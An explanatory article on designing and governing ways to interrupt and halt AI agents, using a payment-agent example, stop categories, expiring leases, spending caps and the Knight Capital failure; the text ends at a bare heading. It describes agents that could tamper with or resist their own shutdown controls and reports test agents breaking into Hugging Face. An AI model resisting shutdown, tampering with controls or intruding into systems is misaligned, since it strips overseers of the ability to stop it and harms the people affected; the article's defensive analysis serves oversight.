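# Interrupting and halting automated generative AI systems: design and governance

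## What it means to stop an automated generative system

Generative AI systems produce text, images and computer code, and a growing number also act on what they produce by sending messages, changing files and moving money. A chatbot stops by itself when its answer ends, but a system working alone on a long task may run for hours. The people responsible for it need a way to stop it soon enough to matter and without causing new damage. Engineers have to build that ability, and firms, courts and governments have to decide who holds it and when they may use it.

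A wholesaler might use an AI agent to pay its suppliers. An agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it carry out many steps and act on other systems with little supervision. The model itself only takes in text and produces text. When an invoice arrives, the harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, passes it to the model. The model writes a request to pay a certain supplier a certain sum, and the harness carries out the request. The harness does this work through tools, in this case a mail reader, the accounts ledger and a link to the bank. The tools work only with credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys that show the harness may use an account. All of this runs on servers, which the wholesaler probably rents.

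The distinction between model and harness matters for stopping a system because the model can act only through the harness. The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that a model asked to send an email only emits a request. Even a model's written plan to resist its own shutdown has no effect until the harness executes it. Because the harness is conventional software, people can stop it by conventional means, such as cancelling a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection.

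At the end of the month, the wholesaler may run a fleet of two hundred copies of its agent at once, each with its own pile of invoices. Several firms are involved in running them. The developer trained the model, the deployer (the wholesaler) put it to use, and the infrastructure operator runs the servers, chips or power supply.

Suppose the agents begin to pay invoices twice. Two payments against one invoice number are a trigger, the evidence that justifies an interruption or starts one automatically. The clerk who notices them may have no login to the harness, while the contractor who could end the program immediately may have no right to do so. Stopping authority, the recognised right to order a halt, often belongs to someone other than the person with the technical means. Those means depend on the stopping site, the place where the halt acts, which may be the model, the tools, the servers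 or the chips. Payment orders already sent to the bank are in-flight actions, and the bank may carry them out even after the wholesaler's systems have stopped. The wholesaler wants to reach a safe state, in which no more money moves and the records are good enough to find the fault and start again. A missed stop lets the double payments continue, while a false stop, made because somebody mistook two legitimate instalments for a duplicate, leaves suppliers unpaid.

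Some protections must be in place before anyone needs to stop the system. An ex ante limit is a bound set before the run and enforced outside the model, such as a daily payment limit at the bank. A veto point is a step at which a named person or check can block an action, such as a required clerk's signature on every payment above a set amount.

### Grades of interruption

An interruption is any intervention that slows, pauses, redirects or stops a system while it is running. A halt is an interruption after which the system takes no further action until someone restarts it. Interventions range from minor adjustments to full withdrawal, and two of those described below, reversal and recall, affect more than a single run.

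| Grade | What happens in the wholesaler's case | What stays live |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | The harness lets through ten payments an hour instead of a thousand | Everything, at a slower pace |
| Pausing | The agent waits for a clerk's answer or for a timer to run out | Program, memory and credentials |
| Redirecting | A person tells it mid-run to skip one supplier and carry on | Everything, with a changed task |
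| Withdrawing permissions | It loses the bank login but still reads invoices and drafts payments | The remaining tools |
| Halting | It takes no further action until someone restarts it | Its saved place in the work, and perhaps its login |
| Shutting down | The operator ends the programs, cancels the credentials and gives up the servers | Stored records |
| Reversing effects | Staff claw back the wrong payments and correct the ledger | Possibly the agent itself, unless someone has also halted it |
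| Recalling the model | The developer withdraws the model from every customer | Other models, and any copies beyond the developer's reach |

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) similarly advises agent developers to provide graded steps, from throttling and pausing through isolation to full termination. The report covers AI safety research and practice and grew out of a scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026. One of its examples is IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, whose "containment ladder" begins with limits on how often an agent may call its tools and ends with a kill switch from which the agent does not recover. Smaller steps are useful in practice because a clerk whose only button stops every payment in the firm has good reason to hesitate before pressing it.

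Reversal is the least certain item in the table. Bengio and colleagues include Google Cloud's "undo stack" in their collection of proposals. It bundles an agent's actions into groups that an operator can reverse together. This works well for ledger entries, but nobody can unsend an email that its recipient has read, and Perez notes that unwinding a completed financial trade is slow, costly and incomplete.

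A recall withdraws a whole product, regardless of what any one copy is doing. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and restored access in stages until July 1. A developer can recall a model this way only if the model runs on machines the developer controls. Once the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can keep a copy, and Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting spread of risk as irreversible.

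Stopping a system is different from slowing the development of AI, though news reports often cover the two together. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to control the pace of frontier automated AI development, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators and coordinated checkpoints as capabilities grow. Perez observes that such measures govern how fast capabilities advance but do not settle how to stop a system already in operation. Slower research would not stop the wholesaler's double payments, and the wholesaler could halt its whole fleet without any laboratory changing its plans. Systems that are not on sale may also need halting. The OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested at the time.

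### What machine safety contributes

Engineers have built stopping devices for machines for more than a century, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. The international standard for the emergency stop, the familiar red button, is ISO 13850. As quoted by Perez, it requires that a "single human action" trigger the stop and that the stop override all other functions. The emergency stop backs up the guards and interlocks that prevent injury automatically, but it works only if a person recognises the danger and acts. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

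A dead man's switch stops a system without anyone having to act. A train driver holds down a handle or pedal, and the brakes come on if the driver lets go. The equivalent for an agent is a credential that expires after, say, fifteen minutes unless a supervisor renews it, so the agent's payments stop if the supervisor falls ill or loses the connection. The switch failed in the 2003 Waterfall rail disaster near Sydney, when the driver had a heart attack and the weight of his body kept the pedal down. Many trains now sound a signal at intervals and brake unless the driver responds. A script that renews the agent's credential every fourteen minutes would likewise keep the agent running when nobody is supervising it.

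IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop removes power immediately, according to *Stop Categories*, a page in a manual from the robot maker Universal Robots. Schneider Electric calls this an uncontrolled stop, because the machine has no power left to slow itself. In category 1, the machine keeps its power until it has come to a controlled stop, and then loses it. Category 2 is also a controlled stop, but the power stays on afterwards. According to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, categories 0 and 1 may be used when there is danger, but category 2 may be used only to change the operating mode.

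For an agent the nearest thing to power is access, meaning the credentials and the running program that uses them.

- **Category 0:** an administrator cancels the bank login and kills the harness in the same second. No new payment goes out. But the last one may have left just before the ledger recorded it, and an agent that trusts the ledger will pay it again after a restart.
- **Category 1:** the harness accepts no new invoices, sees the current payment through to the bank and into the ledger, and only then cancels the login and closes the program. The records come out clean, at the price of a few more seconds of access for an agent that may itself be the danger.
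- **Category 2:** the agent stops sending payments but keeps its login, its memory and its place in the queue. This suits a software update. The rule about danger carries over well, since a suspect agent with a working bank login is one fault away from using it.

Which of the first two is safer depends on what the system is doing. Perez gives the example of chemical plants, where cutting the power at once may cause the gas release that the stop was meant to prevent. Stopping a generative system also differs from stopping a machine because the system's earlier actions can still have effects. An escalator's steps stop hurting people when it stops, but the payment orders from the wholesaler's harness are still at the bank after the harness stops.

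### From Wiener's warning to the stop button in law

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that if a machine handles its data faster than people can keep up, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who might have drowned while searching his master's library for the right spell. He also imagined a bottle factory, set to produce as much as possible, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. In May 2024, around the time of a summit in Seoul, the UK government announced that sixteen companies, including OpenAI and xAI, had agreed to voluntary safety commitments. In the copy held in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits the companies to set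 thresholds for severe risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below them. It does not mention how to halt a system that is already running, although CNET's *AI 'Kill Switch' Promised by Tech Heavyweights. What It Means for Safety* reported that the companies would build a "kill switch" into their tools. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems through a "stop" button or a similar procedure, and a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 is titled the AI Kill Switch Act.

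### Perez's four questions

Perez thinks the image misleads. A switch is a device, he argues, whereas stopping is something institutions do, and he asks four things of any arrangement for it:

1. What can people stop, at which site, how quickly and with what side effects? He calls these the technical affordances.
2. Who may stop it, and against whose objection? This is interruption authority.
3. What evidence is enough to justify a stop? These are the epistemic triggers.
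4. Whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or disputing a stop? This is epistemic standing.

Stopping an escalator is simple because the button stops the steps, anyone present may press it, and people can see the danger without training. On a railway, a passenger may raise the alarm, but drivers and controllers have to coordinate the stop with the other trains on the line.

Every question is harder to answer for the wholesaler's agents. The developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of the system, but on Perez's account none of them can stop all of it. The firm that benefits from the agents' work mostly judges the evidence itself, and the system may corrupt that evidence. Wiener compared this part of the problem to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles may be unable to stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. Knowledge is also scattered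 among the clerk who sees duplicates, the developer who knows how the model tends to behave, and the supplier who notices being paid twice. In Perez's reading, the law provides no way to combine their accounts.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how much the four answers can differ. Anthropic could clearly cut off access, but the evidence, the final say on the models' safety, and whether the decision belonged to the company or the government were all in dispute. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. Perez concludes from cases like this that stopping is fundamentally a sociotechnical and legal problem rather than an engineering one. His railway examples support this conclusion less well than the Anthropic case does because, as he says himself, no rule can shorten a train's braking distance,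 and law can only set speeds and spacing to suit it.

### Interruptibility and tampering

Interruptibility is the eighth of ten principles for managing agents in the companion report to the Singapore Consensus. Bengio and colleagues define it as the ability of human operators to "safely pause, redirect, stop, and reverse an AI agent's actions at any point", and require that the agent cannot tamper with the mechanisms for doing so.

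A sufficiently capable agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and work against it, whereas a train, as Perez puts it, resists stopping only through its momentum. The companion report's remedy is to place the controls outside the agent's reasoning, as privileges of the surrounding system. If a wholesaler gives its agent administrator rights over the server it runs on, the agent's request to raise a daily limit or restart a closed program may succeed. Without those rights, the request fails however often the agent repeats it. Huawei's rules for agents on its HarmonyOS operating system take this approach and forbid them to disable the "back" key or the functions that end a program.

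In the companion report, agent developers build the mechanisms, deployers decide how serious an anomaly must be before they use them, and whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs has to undo its effects where necessary. The definition works better as a standard for today's agents than as a description of them, since an agent that sends money or email will sometimes do things that no operator can reverse. Its scope is also narrower than it looks. The controls in the companion report address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, and Bengio and colleagues expressly leave out agents that pursue the wrong goals while working exactly as their builders designed them. This omission is awkward because such agents would have the most reason to tamper.

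## Why cheap generation makes the power to stop more important

An agent that tampers with its controls is hard to stop even if it is the only one running. Large numbers create a difficulty of their own, with no tampering involved. A wholesaler that goes from one payment agent to two hundred does not hire two hundred clerks to watch them. The argument that this makes stopping more important has four premises and a conclusion:

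1. Producing text, code and actions with AI keeps getting cheaper.
2. The volume of all three therefore rises.
3. The human attention available to check them does not rise with it.
4. Some of their effects are permanent.
5. The scarce resource therefore becomes the ability to refuse an action before it happens and to stop a system that is already acting.

Economists have worked out the third premise most fully. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time and experience. They call the growing set of tasks that firms can afford to automate but not to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". A firm that deploys agents on these tasks keeps the gains and leaves part of the risk to others, so it has a private incentive to proceed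 without verification. The economists also suggest that chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first because a person can judge the output in seconds.

Their model is theoretical, and its scarce input is verification. Stopping is a further step, because a clerk who checks a payment and finds it is bad may still be unable to block the next one. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about attention from a software company's records. Wiener's 1960 version of the argument concerned the speed of machines, not their cost.

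Perez writes that the "novelty of agentic AI is not one of scale" and points instead to its resistance to being stopped. His view is compatible with an emphasis on scale, and simple arithmetic shows how the two combine.

### Counting the harm done before a halt

The expected number of harmful actions before a halt is a product of three numbers:

Expected harmful actions = actions per minute × harmful share × minutes until the halt takes effect

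Suppose ten agents each take 6 actions a minute, one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a halt takes 20 minutes. The fleet takes 60 actions a minute, so it takes 60 × 0.001 × 20 = 1.2 harmful actions on average before it stops. With a thousand agents, the average rises to 120. The operator can bring it back to 1.2 by cutting the fleet's action rate, the share of actions that are harmful, or the halt time to a hundredth of its value.

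| Case | Actions per minute | Harmful share | Delay | Expected harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents | 60 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 minutes | 1.2 |
| A thousand agents | 6,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 minutes | 120 |
| A thousand agents, fewer actions | 60 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 minutes | 1.2 |
| A thousand agents, lower harmful share | 6,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 20 minutes | 1.2 |
| A thousand agents, faster halt | 6,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 12 seconds | 1.2 |

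The simplest remedy is to reduce the number of actions, which spending and rate caps can enforce. But if a fleet of a thousand agents is limited to 60 actions a minute, each agent acts only about once every 17 minutes, which defeats much of the purpose of running so many.

The operator can lower the share of harmful actions without slowing the fleet, but it is hard to prove that the share is low. To be 95% confident that fewer than one action in 100,000 is harmful, the operator would have to examine a random sample of about 300,000 actions and find no harmful ones. The fleet produces that many in fifty minutes. A clerk who spends a minute on each would need 5,000 hours, or more than two working years.

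A faster halt doesn't reduce the fleet's output, but twelve seconds is too short for someone to notice a problem, call a manager and get agreement, so either the halt must start automatically or the person who sees the problem must already have the authority to act. An operator can also improve all three numbers by a factor of about 4.6, which has the same effect as improving one of them a hundredfold and allows a delay of a little over four minutes.

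The delay in halting a system runs from the first harmful action, so it includes the time people take to notice and decide, and the time the controls take to work. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of OpenAI's agents, Perez notes that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced it to its own fleet four days later. If the halt had depended on OpenAI recognising its own agents, it would have come far too late.

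In the formula, resistance of the kind Perez worries about lengthens the delay. If a thousand agents extend the delay from twenty minutes to a day, the expected number of harmful actions rises from 120 to 8,640. For ten agents and the same one-day delay, it would be about 86. More agents therefore multiply the harm that resistance makes possible. However, the formula counts only the number of actions, not their severity, and a single agent capable of one catastrophic action would be dangerous at any scale.

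The expected number of harmful actions is only an average. Copies of one model tend to share its faults, so their mistakes may happen at the same time. If a large fleet takes 120,000 actions every twenty minutes, 120 may be harmful in each period, scattered at random. Or a shared fault may make all 120,000 harmful in one period out of 1,000, with no harmful actions in the rest. Both cases average 120 harmful actions per period, but checks on individual actions might be enough in the first, while the second needs a way to halt the whole fleet at once.

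### How fast generation is getting cheaper

The cost of generation depends on whether the buyer wants last year's capability or this year's. The research group Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model able to match each score that well-known models had reached on six benchmarks, or standard tests. The price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell by a factor of 40 a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in March 2023, and in December 2024 a small model called Phi 4 beat its score at $0.12 per million. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* dates the comparison to the two years ending in March 2025. The steepest drops came in the last of those years, and Epoch was unsure that they would continue.

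Prices per token can mislead because newer models often reason at length and use more tokens on the same question. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated the cost of running each model on a whole test, multiplying the number of tokens it used by the price per token at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year among the models that offered the best value. The researchers attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer.

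The most recent figures show a slower decline. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, not only the cheapest, to estimate how the price per token changed at constant capability. It fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%), but did not fall in the last six months of that period. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price of a completed task. However, the task data relied on token counts from a single measurement in mid-2026, and were too limited to rule out Emberson and Roodman's estimate, reported by Zhu, that this price has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

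Hardware, at least, is still improving. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in AI chip performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023. The first premise is safe for a wholesaler whose agents do the same job every month with whichever model is cheapest, but it may well be false for a firm that always buys the newest model.

### More code, and not many more reviewers

The volume of work can rise even when each piece costs more. A study by He and colleagues followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer, in June 2025, set engineers the goal of doubling their output with AI within twelve months. The measure of output was the pull request, a proposed change to shared code that colleagues can review before it goes in. The company set no limits on the use of its AI tools. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on one of them, Claude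 Code, rose from $42 to $856 for each developer who submitted changes. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold, so spending per pull request increased more than tenfold, to roughly $20, which was still small beside an engineer's wages. The second premise probably depends on the price of AI work relative to human work, which can be low enough to raise volume even if it has stopped falling.

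The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using colleagues whose AI use had not changed as a check on what else was happening at the company. Volume outran the people available to review it:

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
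| People reviewing, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. These figures come from one company that is enthusiastic about AI and spends generously, and its developers chose when to adopt the tools. The growth in output is therefore closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

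*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides broader but rougher evidence from the public repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use had a formal review by another person, the same as in early 2024. Among contributors classed as fleet operators, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Because this group already reviewed less in early 2024, habit accounts for part of the gap. The difference between AI and non-AI pull requests in general was only 8 percentage points, and it disappeared after adjusting for who the contributors were.

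*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the code-hosting site, to track whether the extra code led to more finished software and more use. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Adopting the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (recorded bundles of changes) by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and the number of finished releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, new apps became more common, but total use of new apps did not grow.

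Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that people still have to review, test and release what AI writes. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25. At any value below 1, even unlimited code cannot make up for a shortage of people at the later stages. Part of the pattern may have other explanations. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found that software packages created after ChatGPT's release had about 13 releases in their first year, compared with 6 for those created in 2014, but the rise began in 2019, before modern AI coding tools existed.

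Economists see a slow approval stage as a bottleneck, but it also gives someone a chance to say no. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood's account of the study for MIT Sloan, includes advice that managers use AI to cut the red tape around approvals. Some of that red tape is surely useless, but some may explain why a 180% rise in commits produced only a 30% rise in releases. An agent with a bank login can act without any such approval stage unless its owner builds one.

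### Objections

Cheap generation also makes checking cheap, since a firm can have one model review another's work. The company that He and colleagues studied did this on a large scale, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. An automated check can also raise an alarm within seconds, which makes a twelve-second halt conceivable. This is a serious objection to the third premise, because humans do not have to do all the checking that matters.

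Its weakness is that the two models may miss the same things, which is why Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence. Suppose a checker misses one harmful action in a hundred, independently of the agent's errors. For the thousand-agent fleet, it would lower the expected number of harmful actions in twenty minutes from 120 to 1.2. If the checker shares the agent's blind spots on half of the harmful actions and lets all of those through, the expected number is about 61. Tests that happened to avoid the shared blind spots would still show the checker missing only about one harmful action in a hundred.

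Automated review also leaves people with work to do. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, 89% of developers checked whether the AI comments on pull requests they reviewed were valid. Teams that used AI for review still had difficulty with volume, and the interviews suggest that rising volume had pushed them towards AI review. The data are correlational, but they give little support to the idea that automated review has already solved the problem.

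Another objection is that more output doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Much of the new software in Demirer and colleagues' data has hardly any users, so it can harm hardly anyone, and if the harmful share falls as fast as volume rises, total harm stays the same. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of reverts (pull requests that undo an earlier change) fell slightly, but the number of reverts per developer rose 1.4 times because pull requests overall rose 1.8 times. By this measure, the average change became slightly safer while the number of bad changes grew. Reverts are a coarse measure, and they miss defects that nobody has found yet.

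The harm done by stopping is a harder objection to answer. With a thousand agents at work, a one-minute halt holds up nearly 6,000 legitimate actions, so a false stop does more damage than it did with ten agents. The people who could once have taken over by hand may also be gone. Catalini and colleagues expect expertise to decline because junior staff acquire it by doing the routine work that firms now automate. A manager facing these risks will want better evidence before halting anything. Collecting it takes time, so the delay may grow just as each minute of it does more damage. The best available answer is to make stops smaller. A wholesaler that can halt the five agents dealing with a suspect supplier, and leave the rest running, has much less reason to wait.

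The most serious objection is that many harmful actions may be reversible. Almost all the evidence on volume comes from software, where changes are unusually easy to undo. Demirer and colleagues describe a commit as reversible by definition. If staff could reverse nine in ten of the large fleet's 120 harmful actions, 12 would be permanent, and repairing the other 108 would use up attention that is already short. But if staff could reverse all 120 with little effort, the wholesaler could let the agents run and correct the accounts on Friday, and a late halt would lead to little more than some overtime.

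The fourth premise therefore matters most. Without permanent effects, people to check and repair the work would be the scarce resource, much as Catalini and colleagues argue, and stopping would be one convenience among several. It is also the least measured premise, since the studies of price and review did not count how many of an agent's actions are irreversible. That number depends heavily on the tools an agent can use. The wholesaler's agent does almost nothing permanent if it can only draft payments, but with a bank login it can do something permanent every few seconds. If the agent instead queues its payments for release at five o'clock, it can make just as many, and the wholesaler can cancel any of them before then.

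## Limits fixed before a run begins

Holding payments in a queue until five o'clock is an ex ante limit. The wholesaler sets it once, before the agents start, and it works whether or not anyone is watching the agents. Nobody has to spot a fault, find the right manager or argue over the evidence. But the wholesaler has to guess in advance how much freedom the work will need.

A limit that exists only in the agent's instructions gives much weaker protection. On long tasks, the software condenses the record of earlier steps to fit the amount of text the model can handle, and a constraint may drop out. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) raised this problem in August 2026 in interim advice on autonomous agents, according to Turner in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. An instruction to pay no more than $5,000 at a time could disappear this way during a run. The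 wholesaler can instead set the limit in a payment gateway, a small program between the harness and the bank that blocks any larger payment. The model cannot change the gateway's settings, so the limit still applies if the instruction is lost.

### What the limits cover

| Limit | Example for the payment agent | What enforces it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The run ends after two hours | The server's operating system closes the program | Anything the agent does in those two hours |
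| Tokens | Two million per run | The service running the model stops answering | A payment of any size, which takes a few dozen tokens to request |
| Money | $60,000 a day | The gateway or the bank | Harm that costs no money, such as a leaked price list |
| Number of actions | 300 tool calls per run | The harness counts them | The size of each action |
| Rate | Ten payments an hour | The gateway | A slow loss over many days |
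| Permissions | Reading invoices and drafting payments only | The access controls of the ledger and the bank | Misuse of the access that remains |
| Expiring credentials | The bank login lapses after 15 minutes | The bank's login server | The minutes left on the login |
| Bans on irreversible actions | No deleting of ledger entries | The harness has no function for it | Actions that nobody recognised as irreversible |
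| Starting further agents | No more than 100 running at once | The program that launches agents | What each of the 100 does |

Permissions and bans can rule out whole kinds of failure, while the other limits mostly restrict how large a failure can get. An opinion article in Gulf News points out that an agent allowed to review invoices need not be able to release money or change a supplier's bank details. The bank details are easy to overlook, but an agent that can edit them could lead a clerk to approve, in good faith, a payment to the wrong account.

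Permissions can also change during a run. Bengio and colleagues describe an approach from Google that matches an agent's permissions to its current task. Under this approach, the wholesaler's agent would have no access to the bank while reading the morning's mail.

OpenAI's guidance on agents recommends excluding some actions entirely. The simplest way is to give the agent no tool for them. If the harness has no function for deleting a ledger entry, a request to delete one fails. This offers little protection, however, if the agent also has a general-purpose tool such as a command line, which can delete files.

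Limits on starting further agents matter because the other limits often apply to one agent at a time. Suppose each agent may start three more. After five generations there are 364 agents, which can together spend $7.28 million if each has its own allowance of $20,000. The launching program can prevent this by counting the agents already running and taking each new agent's budget out of its parent's. The new agent's login should also expire no later than its parent's. Bengio and colleagues add that an agent should not be able to transfer its credentials, so that a new agent cannot borrow its parent's login.

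### Run until stopped, or stop unless renewed

Most software runs until someone stops it. A person has to notice the problem, the order to stop has to reach the right machine, and the machine has to carry it out. If any of these steps fails, an agent that pays invoices, for example, will keep paying them. With the opposite default, used in a dead man's switch, the agent's access expires unless someone renews it, so the payments end if communication breaks down. This makes missed stops less likely but false stops more likely.

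Computer scientists call an expiring permission of this kind a lease. Gray and Cheriton described leases in 1989 as a way to keep copies of a file consistent when a machine holding one of them crashed or lost contact. Researchers have since proposed similar expiring licences for processors. For the payment agent, the gateway could run a 15-minute lease as follows:

1. When the supervisor starts the run, the gateway sets the expiry time to 15 minutes from now.
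2. If a valid renewal arrives before the expiry time, the gateway resets it to 15 minutes from now.
3. When the agent requests a payment, the gateway checks its own clock. Before the expiry time, it passes on any payment within the caps. After that time, it blocks every payment.
4. Once the lease has expired, a late renewal has no effect. The supervisor has to start the run again.

Suppose the supervisor starts the agent at 10:00 and renews the lease at 10:10, which moves the expiry time to 10:25. At 10:12 her internet connection fails. The agent can keep making payments until 10:25, after which every request fails without anyone needing to send a stop order. If she normally renews every ten minutes, the lease has between five and fifteen minutes left whenever she loses contact. The gateway has to check the lease at every payment, because if it checked only at login, the agent could keep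 making payments after the lease expired.

Renewing leases takes attention, which is already scarce. A supervisor who had to renew separate leases for two hundred agents every ten minutes would make 1,200 renewals an hour. She would soon hand the job to a script, which would defeat the purpose of the leases. A better arrangement has two levels. A monitoring program renews the short leases only while its checks find no duplicate payments, so payments stop if it finds one or if it crashes. A person renews one longer lease for the whole fleet, perhaps twice a day, after looking at the accounts.

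Cloud services already offer credentials that expire. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends them so that "agents don't operate in perpetuity". The credentials work as a lease only if a person or an independent check decides whether to renew them.

### How much a payment agent can lose

Suppose the gateway allows at most $5,000 per payment and $20,000 in any 60-minute period, with a 15-minute lease. The agent develops a fault just after the supervisor's last renewal, and every payment it makes from then on is lost. Four payments of $5,000 use up the hourly allowance, so the loss cannot exceed $20,000.

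Shortening the lease to five minutes doesn't reduce that figure, because the agent can make four payments in a few seconds. The wholesaler would do better to replace the hourly cap with one of $5,000 in any 15 minutes. This allows the same total over an hour but cuts the worst case under a 15-minute lease to $5,000. A longer lease raises the worst case. With the original hourly cap and an eight-hour lease, the agent could use eight hourly allowances and lose $160,000.

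Small details of the gateway's design can change the result:

- If the hourly allowance resets on the hour, a lease running from 9:50 to 10:05 covers two allowances, and the agent can lose $40,000 in those 15 minutes.
- If the gateway checks only that the total so far is below $20,000, the last payment can take it almost $5,000 over the cap.

The lease also limits losses only after the renewals stop. A supervisor who doesn't notice a problem for three hours may keep renewing it, and the agent could spend four hourly allowances, or $80,000, before the final lease ends. A daily cap of $60,000 would stop the payments sooner, even if she never noticed.

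Suppose the wholesaler splits the work among a hundred agents, each with the same limits. If they share a fault, they can lose $2 million in the time it would take one agent to lose $20,000, without any agent exceeding its cap. A shared cap solves this, with the gateway keeping one running total for the whole fleet.

| Arrangement | Most the wholesaler can lose after the last renewal |
|---|---|
| One agent, 15-minute lease | $20,000 |
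| One agent, eight-hour lease | $160,000 |
| A hundred agents with separate caps, 15-minute lease | $2,000,000 |
| A hundred agents with one shared cap, 15-minute lease | $20,000 |

The gateway must check the shared total and deduct the payment from it in a single step. Otherwise, if $5,000 is left and all hundred agents request it at once, the gateway may approve all $500,000 before it records any of the payments. One faulty agent can also use up a shared cap, so it makes sense to keep a smaller cap on each agent as well. If the gateway loses the total, it has to block all payments until somebody restores the figure, so a bookkeeping fault causes a false stop for the whole fleet.

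These figures cover only money that passes through the gateway. If some agents can pay through another account, the wholesaler needs a bank limit that covers both kinds of payment.

### Knight Capital

Automated trading has tested limits of this kind for years. Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its order-routing software ran out of control for about 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

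Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. While installing new code, a technician missed one of eight servers, which still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new system accidentally activated it. The old code had counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when a customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the code, so the server kept sending orders. From 212 customer orders it produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades for each order. Knight ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of shares in some companies and had sold short another $3.15 billion in others, shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

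The company had a $2 million limit on the account where these positions were building up. At the morning's average pace, the positions would have passed it in under a second, but nothing connected the limit to the software sending the orders. Senior staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen. The screen did not display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. An internal system had also sent staff 97 emails about the underlying error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

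Knight's other checks came too early. The SEC found that the company had controls in the systems that handled orders before the router, but inadequate ones at the last point before orders went to the market. A simple comparison of the orders entering the router with those leaving it could have exposed the fault. For the wholesaler's agents, the equivalent point is the gateway, which a payment reaches after the model and harness and before the bank.

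Knight's technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, but this made it worse because the old code began running on those servers too. The company had no procedures for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

If the $2 million limit had automatically blocked new orders, and Knight had lost the same share of its positions, about 7%, the loss would have been around $140,000. Orders already on their way would probably have made it somewhat higher. The block might also have interrupted some legitimate trading, because the account held positions from other sources, but avoiding the much larger loss would have easily justified that.

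### Trading rules and market-wide halts

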